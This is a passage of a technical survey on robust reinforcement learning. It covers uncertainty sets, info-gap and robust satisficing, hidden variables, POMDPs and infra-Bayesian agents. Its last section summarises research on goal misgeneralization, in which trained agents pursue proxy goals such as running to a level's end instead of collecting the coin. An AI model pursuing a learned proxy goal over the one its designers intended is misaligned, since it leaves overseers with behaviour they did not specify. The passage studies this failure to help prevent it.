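| $L_1$ distance $e$ | Probability moved at each step | Maximum loss, simulation lemma | Maximum loss, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The actual loss can be this large, as a two-state example from Lobel and Parr shows. In the model, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a value of 100. In reality, it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of entering a state with no reward and no exit, so its value is $1/(1-0.99\times0.99)$, or about 50. The loss equals their bound, so no analysis can tighten the bound without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this as a reason to improve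 model training instead of looking for better bounds.

A set that is too small still makes the certificate more realistic. If the designers had allowed for a 0.5 per cent chance of failure per step, the certificate would have been about 67. If no better policy were available, the agent would still earn 50, but the shortfall would be 17 instead of 50.

The horizon has the largest effect in the formula. At $\gamma=0.9$, the same 1 per cent error lowers the return by at most 0.8 out of a possible 10. A robot that finishes its task in ten steps can therefore tolerate model errors that would be too large for one that runs for hundreds.

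### How the robust choice can be the worse one

When $q$ could be anywhere in [0.007, 0.093], the robust planner chose the detour, which had a certified value of 5 on the assumption that it could not fail. Suppose that the detour now fails 30 per cent of the time, with a reward of −50. It then earns $0.7\times5-0.3\times50=-11.5$ on average. An ordinary planner that sent the robot across would still earn 7, because the crossing has not changed.

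The robust planner did worse because it subtracted value only for the uncertainty that the engineers had modelled. This moves the policy towards actions that nobody has examined closely. Allowing the detour a failure probability of just over 1 per cent in the set would have corrected the mistake, because the detour's worst-case value would have dropped below the crossing's 4.4. With the same margin of error as the crossing, 0.043, the detour would have had a worst-case value of 2.6.

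An uncertainty set that is uneven across actions can therefore be more dangerous than one that is uniformly small. Before deployment, engineers can list the actions the robust policy prefers and check whether each looks safe because evidence supports it or because its uncertainty set is a single point.

### Larger shifts, new shifts and impossible events

Leaving the set usually does the least harm when the shift is a larger version of one the engineers modelled. If $q$ rises to 0.15, the robot on the detour loses nothing, because its policy already avoids slippery floors. With the narrower interval [0.02, 0.08], the robot crosses and earns 1 instead of its certified 5.2, but the loss grows by a steady 0.6 for each percentage point that $q$ rises. Robust methods likewise kept about half of their advantage under the strongest shifts in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

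There is no such reason for optimism about unmodelled kinds of shift, such as the failing detour or the thruster limit missing from the autonomous boat's simulator. The bound above still applies, but engineers cannot calculate $e$ for a change they have not thought of.

When every kernel in the set assigns zero probability to a transition, whether enlarging the set helps depends on the choice of distance. In Lobel and Parr's example, failure is impossible in the model but has a probability of 0.01 in reality. An $L_1$ ball of radius 0.02 covers the failure, but no KL ball of any radius does, so a KL certificate stays at 100 for a policy that will earn 50.

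Designers who prefer KL can give each known failure state a small probability in the nominal model. If that probability is 0.001, a radius of about 0.014 is enough to cover an increase to 0.01.

Data without failures is weak evidence that failure is impossible. An agent would need about 300 steps without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent per step with 95 per cent confidence. It would need about 5,600 such steps, all under deployment conditions, to show that failures reduce the expected return of 100 by at most 5.

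### Is it worth searching around a poor estimate?

The same difficulty has produced a long dispute over info-gap decision theory, a method for choosing under severe uncertainty that the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. The method starts from a best estimate and surrounds it with sets $\mathcal{U}(\alpha)$ that grow with $\alpha$. The user states a minimum acceptable return $r_c$, and the method chooses the policy that tolerates the largest error before its worst case drops below that minimum:

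$$\hat\alpha(\pi)=\max\Big\{\alpha:\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}(\alpha)}R(\pi,P)\ge r_c\Big\}$$

If the minimum is 4, the crossing stays acceptable until $q$ reaches 0.10, an error of 0.05 in the estimate. The detour has an estimated failure probability of zero, but it stays acceptable only up to an error of 0.018. Info-gap therefore favours the crossing, which is the right choice if the detour actually fails 30 per cent of the time.

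Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, argues that this kind of analysis is unsuitable for severe uncertainty. It measures how well a decision withstands small errors around an estimate, but under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast, so the truth may be far from the region analysed. For example, although the crossing tolerates more error near the estimate than the detour does, it is worth −20 if oil on the floor raises $q$ to 0.5, while a detour that fails 3 per cent of the time is worth about 3.4.

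In *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014), Sniedovich adds that info-gap derives from maximin, the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced around 1940. That makes it closely related to robust planning. Schapaugh and Tyre (2013) used info-gap to study errors in the transition probabilities of MDPs for conservation, according to an abstract in Technion's info-gap bibliography, *Ecological and Environmental Economics*. In a review quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Hayes and colleagues raise four concerns about such uses in ecology: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in modelling the error, and ad hoc notions of plausibility.

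Defenders reply that people have to decide with the models they have. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) argues that using models is justified even though they are known to err, partly because learning from experience always involves untestable assumptions. If an estimate is the best available, it helps to know how wrong it can be before a decision becomes unacceptable. Defenders also point out that nobody can search the whole range without knowing where it ends, and that an unlimited worst case would make every option look equally bad.

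The reply is a good defence of info-gap as a way to compare options, but it does not show that the chosen option is safe. The largest tolerable error is informative only if there is some reason to think that the real error is smaller. The same condition applies to robust MDPs. A set centred on data from 100 crossings of the real floor meets it, but a ball around an untested simulator does not.

### Setting a target instead of a radius

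One remedy is to limit losses everywhere, with a limit that loosens as conditions move away from the estimate. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the user for a target instead of a radius. Their formulation uses costs. In terms of returns, it finds the policy with the smallest $k$ such that

$$R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \tau-k\,D(P,P_0)\quad\text{for every kernel }P$$

where $\tau$ is the target, $P_0$ is the estimate and $D$ is a distance. The policy has to meet the target if the estimate is correct, and $k$ limits how quickly its return can fall below the target as the estimate gets worse. A manager may find it easier to accept a return 10 per cent below the estimated optimum than to choose a Wasserstein radius.

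Sniedovich had already attacked an approach called "robust satisficing" in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), arguing that it could find only decisions that are robust near a poor estimate. Long and colleagues' version partly answers this objection because its condition covers every distribution. But it still measures distance from the estimate, and the limit can become too loose to be useful. By the simulation lemma, every policy satisfies the condition with $k=4{,}950$ if $\gamma=0.99$, $D$ is the largest $L_1$ distance at any state and action, and $\tau$ is the policy's return under the estimate. The method helps only to the extent that it finds a much smaller $k$.

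Suppose the crossing robot has a target return of 4, and distance is measured by the change in failure probability. The crossing requires a $k$ of about 56.8 and the detour requires 54, so robust satisficing chooses the detour, unlike info-gap. If the detour then fails 30 per cent of the time, the guaranteed return is $4-54\times0.3=-12.2$. The actual return of −11.5 is above this guarantee, but the crossing would have earned 7.

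Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) adapt robust satisficing to sequential decisions in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*. They warn that poor performance outside an ordinary robust model's set could be catastrophic in healthcare or robotics. Their method plans how often the agent should visit each state and take each action, giving later visits less weight. Under the estimated kernel, planned visits to a state must equal the runs that start there plus the transitions into it. Under another kernel, those transitions change and the plan no longer balances. The method minimizes the sum of numbers $k_s$, where $k_s$ limits the imbalance in state $s$ per unit of distance between that kernel and the estimate, but it does not directly limit the loss of return.

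Combining these limits with the Bellman equation gives a bound on return:

$$R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \tau-D(P,P_0)\sum_s k_s\,v_P(s)$$

where $v_P(s)$ is the policy's value from state $s$ under $P$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, this value can reach 100, so even a small imbalance may allow a large loss.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on river swim, a small benchmark in which an agent tries to swim upstream to a large reward. They gave each planner the true kernel and ran the resulting policies on 1,000 altered kernels. Each achieved return below is the predicted return plus the median difference they reported.

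| Planner | Predicted return | Median achieved return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing, target 90% of optimum | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing, target 80% of optimum | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust, radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

Robust satisficing predicted the typical result much better than robust planning did, but its policies performed slightly worse. The experiment is therefore evidence that satisficing gives a more informative forecast, but not that it gives better protection outside the set. A separate test, with kernels estimated from small samples, is more relevant to safety. Ruan and colleagues report that their method had better average and low-percentile returns than the alternatives in most cases of that test.

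Computation is manageable for small problems. With 17 states and 17 actions, a specialized algorithm took about nine seconds, while a general-purpose solver took more than nine minutes.

### Updating the set during deployment

An agent that keeps observing transitions can move its uncertainty set towards the real dynamics. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the agent starts with a prior over transition kernels and updates it after each episode. It then centres an $L_1$ ball on the new average kernel and plans again for the worst case in that ball. The radius stays fixed because recalculating it as the data change would take too much computation.

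Their uncertainty robust Bellman equation (URBE) estimates how unsure the agent should be about its worst-case values:

$$w(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,w(s',a')$$

Here $\hat p$ is the worst distribution in the current set, and $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried the action. The solution $w$ is an upper bound on the variance of the worst-case value. The agent adds random noise scaled by the square root of $w$ to each action's value, so it sometimes tries actions it knows little about.

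The speed of this adaptation depends on the prior. Suppose the robot's prior counts for the 1,000 simulated crossings, with 50 falls, and its set extends 0.043 either side of the average. If the real fall probability is 0.15, the set will not include it until the robot has made about 1,330 real crossings and fallen about 200 times. If the prior counts for only 20 crossings, the set should include it after 27 crossings and about four falls. Engineers who give their simulator more weight will therefore wait much longer for real data to correct its errors. Updating also fails if the prior gives an event zero probability, because Bayes' rule cannot raise it.

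Derman and colleagues also built a neural network version, DQN-URBE, which keeps its uncertainty set fixed and uses only the exploration bonus. They tested it on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. After training converged, they lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25 and continued training. DQN-URBE recovered and reached the maximum reward, while a robust agent without the bonus never returned to its earlier performance.

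In another test, a simulated rover had to cross a grid to reach a goal, with a small chance of failure at each step towards it. The ordinary robust agent avoided failure by never approaching the goal, even under the nominal model. DQN-URBE reached the goal and lost less reward than the non-robust agents as failure became more likely.

The Cartpole result shows that an agent can relearn quickly when dropping the pole does no harm. On a real machine, the exploration that lets the agent recover also causes falls. The rover agent was less cautious than a standard robust agent, which was useful there because the uncertainty set included failure probabilities up to nearly 1. In a hospital or on a road, someone has to decide which experiments the agent may run before its uncertainty set is accurate.

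### Detecting the departure and falling back

An agent can also monitor whether its observations are consistent with the set and switch to a safe action when they are not. How quickly it detects a departure depends on the kind of departure. If the set limits $q$ to 0.093 and the real value is 0.15, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate needs about 190 crossings, including about 28 falls, for an 80 per cent chance of detection. But if the model treats failure on the detour as impossible, a single failure is enough to show that the model is wrong. With a 30 per cent failure rate, the first failure takes three or four trips on average.

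To see how much a quick reaction helps, suppose the robot has ten trips to make, survives its failures and gets no reward when it stays put.

| Rule | Expected total over ten trips |
|---|---|
| Always take the detour | −115 |
| Take the detour, and stop for good after the first failure | −37 |
| Take the detour, and switch to the crossing after the first failure | +10 |
| Always cross | +70 |

Stopping removes about two thirds of the loss, but the loss from the first failure remains. If that failure destroys the robot or kills a patient, detection comes too late. Detection also comes too late in Lobel and Parr's example, where the first sign of trouble is entry into a state with no exit.

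Earlier warnings have to come from measurements that change before anything goes wrong. A wheel that slips slightly more than any kernel in the set predicts is evidence of a different floor, even if the robot stays upright. The boat's engineers could have found the missing limit within seconds by comparing each thruster command with the motor's response.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If checks at every step are independent and each has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 63 per cent. To keep that chance near 5 per cent, each check can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.05 per cent, which delays the detection of real shifts.

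Evidence that the fallback is safe also has to come from somewhere other than the refuted model. The crossing robot's detour was supposed to be the safe option, but it failed. Staying put is safe before the robot starts to cross, but stopping halfway over the gap may be as dangerous as going on. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback on the real machine, in the situations where an alarm could occur, and restrict the policy to states from which the fallback still works.

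## What if the state description leaves out something that matters?

An uncertainty set lets a model's probabilities vary but keeps its list of states fixed. If the state description omits something that affects what happens next, the model has a different kind of error from a wrong probability.

Suppose the floor of the crossing is icy on 10 per cent of days, and the robot's state description does not mention ice. The probability of a fall is 0.40 on an icy floor and 0.01 on a dry one, so the average is 0.049. This is close to the engineers' estimate of 0.05 and well inside the interval [0.007, 0.093], so the model looks sound. In a winter with ice on half the days, the average rises to 0.205 and the crossing is worth −2.3. The average rises because the robot meets ice more often, even though the probability of a fall on each surface is unchanged.

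The omission also breaks the Markov property. If ice lasts all day and the robot crosses several times, the result of each crossing helps predict the next. After a fall on the first crossing, the probability that the floor is icy rises from 0.10 to about 0.82, and the probability of another fall is 0.33. After a successful first crossing, the probability of a fall on the second is only 0.035. No single value of $q$ can match both probabilities. A model with $q$ fixed at 0.049 predicts that the robot will fall on both of its first two crossings 0.24 per cent of the time, but the true rate is 1.6 per cent.

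The confidence interval also becomes unreliable, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that crossings are independent. Suppose the engineers record 10,000 crossings, 1,000 on each of ten days. The formula gives a margin of 0.014 at 95 per cent confidence. But the observed fall rate will be about 0.01 if none of the ten days is icy, 0.049 if one is and 0.088 if two are. The interval contains the true average only if exactly one day is icy, which has about a 39 per cent chance of happening.

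A planner that can observe the ice crosses when the floor is dry, earning 9.4, and takes the detour when it is icy, earning 5. In the original climate, it averages about 9.0 per trip, while the robust planner that cannot observe the ice always takes the detour and earns 5.

### How a large set can absorb a hidden variable

Robust planning can still protect the robot from the ice, provided that the set is rectangular and the adversary can change its choice at every step. Let $c$ be the hidden variable and $h$ the history of states and actions up to the current state $s$. For an agent that cannot see $c$, the probability of each next state is

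$$\Pr(s'\mid h,a)=\sum_c \Pr(c\mid h)\,P(s'\mid s,a,c)$$

This is a mixture of several distributions, one for each value of $c$. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all of those distributions and their mixtures, it contains this one as well, whatever the history. For the action $a$ that the policy takes, the worst-case value $v$ therefore satisfies

$$v(s)\ \le\ \sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid h,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

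Applying the same inequality to each $v(s')$ and at every later step shows that the real return is at least the worst-case value. This holds even if the real process is not Markov in the described states, and planning requires no new algorithm.

To protect the robot here, the interval has to extend to 0.40, which gives the crossing a worst-case value of −14. The robot therefore never crosses, even in a month without ice, and gets about 4 less per trip than a planner that observes the floor. If ice came and went independently before each crossing, the interval would only have to reach 0.205, the highest average, but the crossing would still be worth less than the detour.

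The engineers also need a reason to extend the interval to 0.40 when they have not thought of ice, and their own records may provide one. With 100 crossings a day, the robot falls about 40 times on an icy day and about once on a dry day. Chance alone cannot explain such a difference, so a chart of falls per day, unlike a yearly total, would reveal a hidden variable even if nobody knew what it was.

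Designers sometimes leave out a variable deliberately to make a problem smaller. Petrik and Subramanian, in *RAAM* (2014), study state aggregation, which treats a group of original states as one state. An ordinary method gives the original states in a group fixed weights and plans with the weighted average. RAAM lets an adversary choose the weights, which determine both the group's transition probabilities and its reward. A parameter $\omega$ limits how far the adversary can move the weights in $L_1$ distance, from 0, which keeps them fixed, to 2, which allows any weights.

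If "dry gap" and "icy gap" form one group with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the planner switches to the detour once the adversary can raise the weight on ice to about 0.19. Petrik and Subramanian prove that the robust return is a lower bound on the real return if the allowed weights include the proportions in which the policy visits the original states.

They also compare each method's policy with the best policy that acts the same way throughout each group. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest possible error when one number per group stands in for the optimal values of the original states. The maximum loss of return is

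$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for RAAM}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \text{ for ordinary aggregation}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. RAAM loses at most 20, while the bound on the loss for ordinary aggregation is 3,960, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100. Pessimism helps because it lowers the estimated value of policies that the grouping describes badly, so the planner is less likely to choose them.

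RAAM needs data that identify the original states. It suits designers who know about the ice and want a smaller model, but it cannot detect a variable that nobody recorded.

### What a set of kernels cannot absorb

No kernel in the set can lead to a state that the model does not list. Suppose a fallen robot can block a drain and flood the building, but the model contains only "across" and "fallen". Even if the adversary raises the probability of a fall to 1, the worst result is still −50. Engineers can add a catch-all state with a value of, say, −1,000 and let the adversary send the robot there 0.2 per cent of the time, which lowers the crossing's value by about 2. The certificate then allows for some unforeseen disasters, as long as the guesses for the value and the probability are both pessimistic enough. But the policy still doesn't specify what to do in a flood, because nobody modelled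 what the robot could do during one.

An omitted variable can also change the reward without changing the dynamics. Suppose people sometimes walk under the gap, and a fall onto a person should score −5,000. If someone is there one time in 20, the expected value of crossing is about −5.4, but the planner calculates 7, even if its fall probability of 0.05 is exactly right. Widening the interval for $q$ might happen to make the robot take the detour, but the calculation would still score every fall at −50.

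### Correlations that hold only in training

A hidden variable can mislead an agent even when the agent observes all the quantities that matter for its task. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on the time of day and on human activity, which the car does not observe. Such a common cause is called a confounder, and it creates a spurious correlation, since brightness does not cause traffic. A policy that uses darkness as a sign of an empty road can fail on a night when a big concert brings heavy traffic.

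Their model, a robust state-confounded MDP, puts the uncertainty set around the distribution of the confounder. The environment draws a new confounder $c$ at each step, and the next state depends on it as well as on the current state and action. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ in state $s$, the worst expected value of the next state is

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_c p(c)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,c)\,v(s')$$

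where $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution $p$ of the confounder within a distance $\sigma$ of the one in training. The adversary has to choose a single $p$ for all actions, and the agent maximizes its worst-case return. One change in the confounder can alter brightness and traffic together by a large amount, while the physics of the car stays the same.

Ding and colleagues argue that an ordinary ball around the transition kernel has the wrong shape for this problem. A small ball leaves out heavy traffic at night, and one large enough to include it also includes many situations that could never happen, which makes the policy too cautious.

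They support the argument with a small example. The agent makes one choice, A or B, and then stays where it lands for 100 steps, earning 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a bad one. In training, A always leads to a good state and B to a bad one. In deployment, a confounder may reverse this with probability up to $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.75$, an agent that always chooses A could average as little as 25, while one that tosses a fair coin averages 50 whatever the confounder does.

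An ordinary robust planner with an $(s,a)$-rectangular ball chooses A at every radius below the maximum, and at the maximum A and B tie. Choosing between them by coin toss does not help, because the adversary can spoil each action separately. A large enough ball can cover the confounder's effects, which makes the planner's certificate valid. But at a radius of 0.75 the certificate guarantees only about 0.33 over the 100 steps, because the adversary can interfere again at each step.

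According to the theorem, the advantage is at least an eighth of the total number of steps for every $\sigma$ above one half, but in this example it is $100(\sigma-\tfrac12)$, which is smaller than that until $\sigma$ reaches about 0.63. The coin toss works because, as in the two-lane crossing, one hidden cause affects both actions. An $s$-rectangular set that linked A and B would also lead the planner to toss a coin, so the example counts against $(s,a)$-rectangular balls but not against robust MDPs in general.

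### Testing agents on broken correlations

Ding and colleagues train neural networks with an approximation called RSC-SAC. It picks one coordinate of a recorded state, such as the colour of a cube, and replaces it with the value from another record that differs greatly in that coordinate but little in the others. A learned model then predicts the next state and reward. Training penalises this model for using unnecessary inputs, which encourages it to ignore coincidences. Soft actor-critic trains on a mixture of real and altered data. The method does not search for a worst case.

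They built eight tasks in which deployment reverses a correlation from training. In one driving task, pedestrians always obey the traffic light during training but cross on red in the test. In one robot-arm task, green cubes are always on the left of the table and red ones on the right during training, and the test swaps their positions. The table gives the average reward over the eight tasks, scaled so that ordinary SAC without the shift scores 1.

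| Method | Average without the shift | Average with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| SAC with Gaussian noise on states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| SAC with uniform noise on states | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| ATLA | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Methods designed for small disturbances gave no protection on average, and training with noise made the results worse. RSC-SAC kept most of its reward, although it scored only 0.61 on opening a door whose handle was at an unfamiliar height.

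Ding and colleagues call the two noise methods "RMDP", but they only add random noise to states and do not minimize over a set of kernels. The results are therefore weak evidence about exact robust planning. The tests also favoured RSC-SAC, because its coordinate swaps produce the same kind of unfamiliar combinations that the tests contained.

The method also works in a narrow range of settings. When the cube-lifting task had strong random noise instead of a broken correlation, RSC-SAC scored 0.44 and ordinary SAC 0.46. All the tasks described the state with between 12 and 110 separate numbers, so the algorithm could change colour without changing position. A camera image has no separate entries for colour and position. Swapping coordinates can also break real causal links, and performance fell in both the original and the shifted environments when the algorithm altered more than 80 per cent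 of the training data.

RSC-SAC could not have helped the crossing robot, because no coordinate of the robot's state reveals the ice. The method also does not cover a confounder that affects rewards directly, because in its model, rewards depend only on the state and action.

Recorded data can contain another kind of confounding, between actions and their results. Suppose the 10,000 crossings came from a human operator who could see the ice and always took the detour on icy days. The records would contain only dry crossings, with a fall rate of 0.01 and an upper limit of 0.024. The planner would certify the crossing at about 8.6 and send the robot across on icy days too. Ding and colleagues note that an agent avoids this problem if it can choose its own actions during training, but not if it learns from a fixed data set.

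### Putting the hidden variable in the model

If the designers know about the ice but the robot has no sensor for it, they can model ice as a hidden state, which makes the model a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent receives observations that depend on the state and uses its whole history to choose actions. It can summarize that history as a belief, a probability for each hidden state, and update the belief with Bayes' rule. The rise in the probability of ice from 10 to 82 per cent after a fall is one such update.

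With memory, the robot can recover much of the information the missing sensor would have provided. Suppose it makes ten trips a day and survives its falls. A simple rule is to cross until the first fall and take the detour for the rest of the day.

| Rule | Expected daily total, ice on 10% of days | Expected daily total, ice on 50% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 70.6 | −23.0 |
| Always take the detour | 50.0 | 50.0 |
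| Cross until the first fall, then take the detour | 83.1 | 47.4 |
| See the ice and cross only when dry | 89.6 | 72.0 |

A robust POMDP adds an uncertainty set to this model. If ice could occur on 10 to 40 per cent of days, the rule with memory has a worst-case total of about 56, compared with 50 for the detour. The robot can cross on dry days and still have a better guarantee than the planner that accounted for the ice with a wide interval. However, the robot falls at least once on most icy days, so the rule is unsuitable if a fall would destroy the robot or injure someone.

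Robust POMDPs are much harder to solve than robust MDPs. For a fully observed problem with an $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ uncertainty set, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives strongly polynomial bounds for policy iteration, so the number of arithmetic steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding an optimal policy for an infinite-horizon POMDP is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it for every problem. Robust POMDPs are at least as hard, as Suilen and colleagues point out, because they include ordinary POMDPs as a special case.

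Designers also have to decide whether the adversary must choose the unknown probabilities once or may change them over time, a choice that hardly matters when the agent sees the state. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, illustrate the two options with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with a probability that is unknown but fixed, whereas wind changes from one moment to the next. Iyengar showed that a fixed adversary and a changing one lead to the same value, but Bovy and colleagues prove that this result no longer holds when states are hidden. In their example, the best achievable value is $66\tfrac23$ against a fixed adversary and $65\tfrac12$ against a changing one.

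An adversary gains nothing by changing its behaviour over time if the agent can see the state, because the agent then doesn't need to remember anything. If the state is hidden, the agent has to learn from its history, and an adversary that can change its behaviour may exploit this. For example, it could make the ice harmless in the morning, so that the robot concludes the floor is dry, then make it slippery in the afternoon.

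The order of moves can matter even more. In another of their examples, the value is 150 if the adversary must commit before seeing the agent's action and 30 if it can wait.

Published methods differ in these assumptions. Of the six that Bovy and colleagues classify, four use a changing adversary that sees the agent's action before choosing its own, and two use a fixed adversary that commits before the agent acts. One of the four is presented as a method for a single unknown model, but it computes its solution as if the model could change at every step. Certificates from two of these methods can therefore differ for the same robot and uncertainty set, so engineers need to check which adversary each one assumes.

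Bovy and colleagues translate robust POMDPs into games in which neither player sees everything, and use this to prove that an optimal policy exists when the number of steps is finite. They leave the discounted infinite-horizon case open. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) uses the same connection to handle goals defined over endless runs, such as returning to a charger again and again. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) relates robust POMDPs to games when goals are expressed as rewards.

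### Agents whose hypotheses leave out the real world

Even a POMDP requires a list of the hidden states, and the real world is too complicated for any list to be complete. A Bayesian agent that considers only "dry" and "damp" will eventually become confident in one of them, even if the floor is icy. Researchers call such a problem non-realizable because none of the agent's hypotheses correctly describes its environment.

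One response is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of possible outcome distributions. An environment $\theta$ is consistent with $M$ if

$$\theta(h)(a)\in M(a)\quad\text{for every history } h \text{ and action } a$$

A rectangular uncertainty set can account for a hidden variable if its bounds hold whatever value that variable takes. For example, the probability of a fall may never exceed 0.40 on a floor with ice, dust and a loose tile. A set that allows every fall probability up to 0.40 then includes the true one, even if the state description omits all three hazards.

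The agent can hold several such hypotheses and learn which ones to rely on. Suppose it also considers "the probability of a fall never exceeds 0.03". In a building without ice, both hypotheses are true, and the best worst-case value is 5 for the wider one and 8.2 for the narrower one. An algorithm with low regret for every hypothesis will earn about 8.2 per trip in the long run. With ice, only the wider hypothesis is true, and the algorithm is guaranteed only about 5. A robust planner with one fixed set can guarantee only 5 in both buildings.

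Regret here compares the agent with the best worst-case value under a true hypothesis, while most earlier work compares the agent with the best action for the real environment. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which studies when such learning is computationally feasible, uses the same standard and describes it as easier to meet than a comparison with the best hypothesis in hindsight. By this standard, a robot whose only true hypothesis allows $q$ up to 0.40 has no regret if it always takes the detour, although a robot with an ice sensor would earn 9.0.

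Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working infra-Bayesian agent. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making in which the agent averages over the uncertainties it has reasonable probabilities for and takes the worst case over the rest. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the update rule records the value the agent expected from them. This keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan.

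In the main test, the agent repeatedly chose between two options. The first gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the second with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first option also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case across the safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agent started with a probability for each. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the option with the highest current value. Regret here has its usual meaning, the loss compared with an agent that knows the true world.

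| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule prevented most catastrophes when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, and made no difference when the prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, the rule led to a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse option 99 times at an average loss of 0.4 each. The infra-Bayesian agent almost never chose the better option because it never ruled out the trap.

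This experiment does not test the method on worlds outside the agent's hypotheses, although Aryal and colleagues present it as an answer to such worlds. Both agents' hypotheses included the safe and risky worlds, and the Bayesian agent that failed was wrong only about their probabilities. The method also handles only problems without states, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Testing the larger claim would require a world outside the agent's hypotheses, such as one where the trap moves from one option to the other during a run.

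## Can an agent trained for the worst case still pursue the wrong goal?

A robot trained to reach an exit that is always on the left may learn a proxy goal, "go to the left-hand door", because both goals lead to the same behaviour in training. If the exit then moves to the right, the robot still heads for the left-hand door. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. Robust training could make the robot better at crossing the floor without changing which door it goes to.

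### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first systematic demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used PPO to train neural networks on simple video games with randomly generated levels, typically using 100,000 levels and 200 million steps per agent. They then changed one feature of the levels and watched what the agents did.

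In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and is rewarded for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. In test levels with the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. This failure became much rarer when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

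The researchers also used two mazes. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Scattering the cheese over a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In the other maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice was wrong only if the designers wanted lines.

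In the remaining game, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

It can be hard to tell which proxy goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times. Yet the value network, which had guided the policy's training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the value network had therefore learned different wrong goals. Methods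 such as RFQI and DR-SAC take the worst case over a value network's estimates. If those estimates are high beside a wall and don't depend on the coin, planning for the worst case protects the agent's access to the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but a goal explains its path better than a fixed rule does. On scripted paths in a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths to the goal's old location, and about 7 per cent for paths that imitated an agent lost outside a memorized route.

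### Why an exact planner avoids this error

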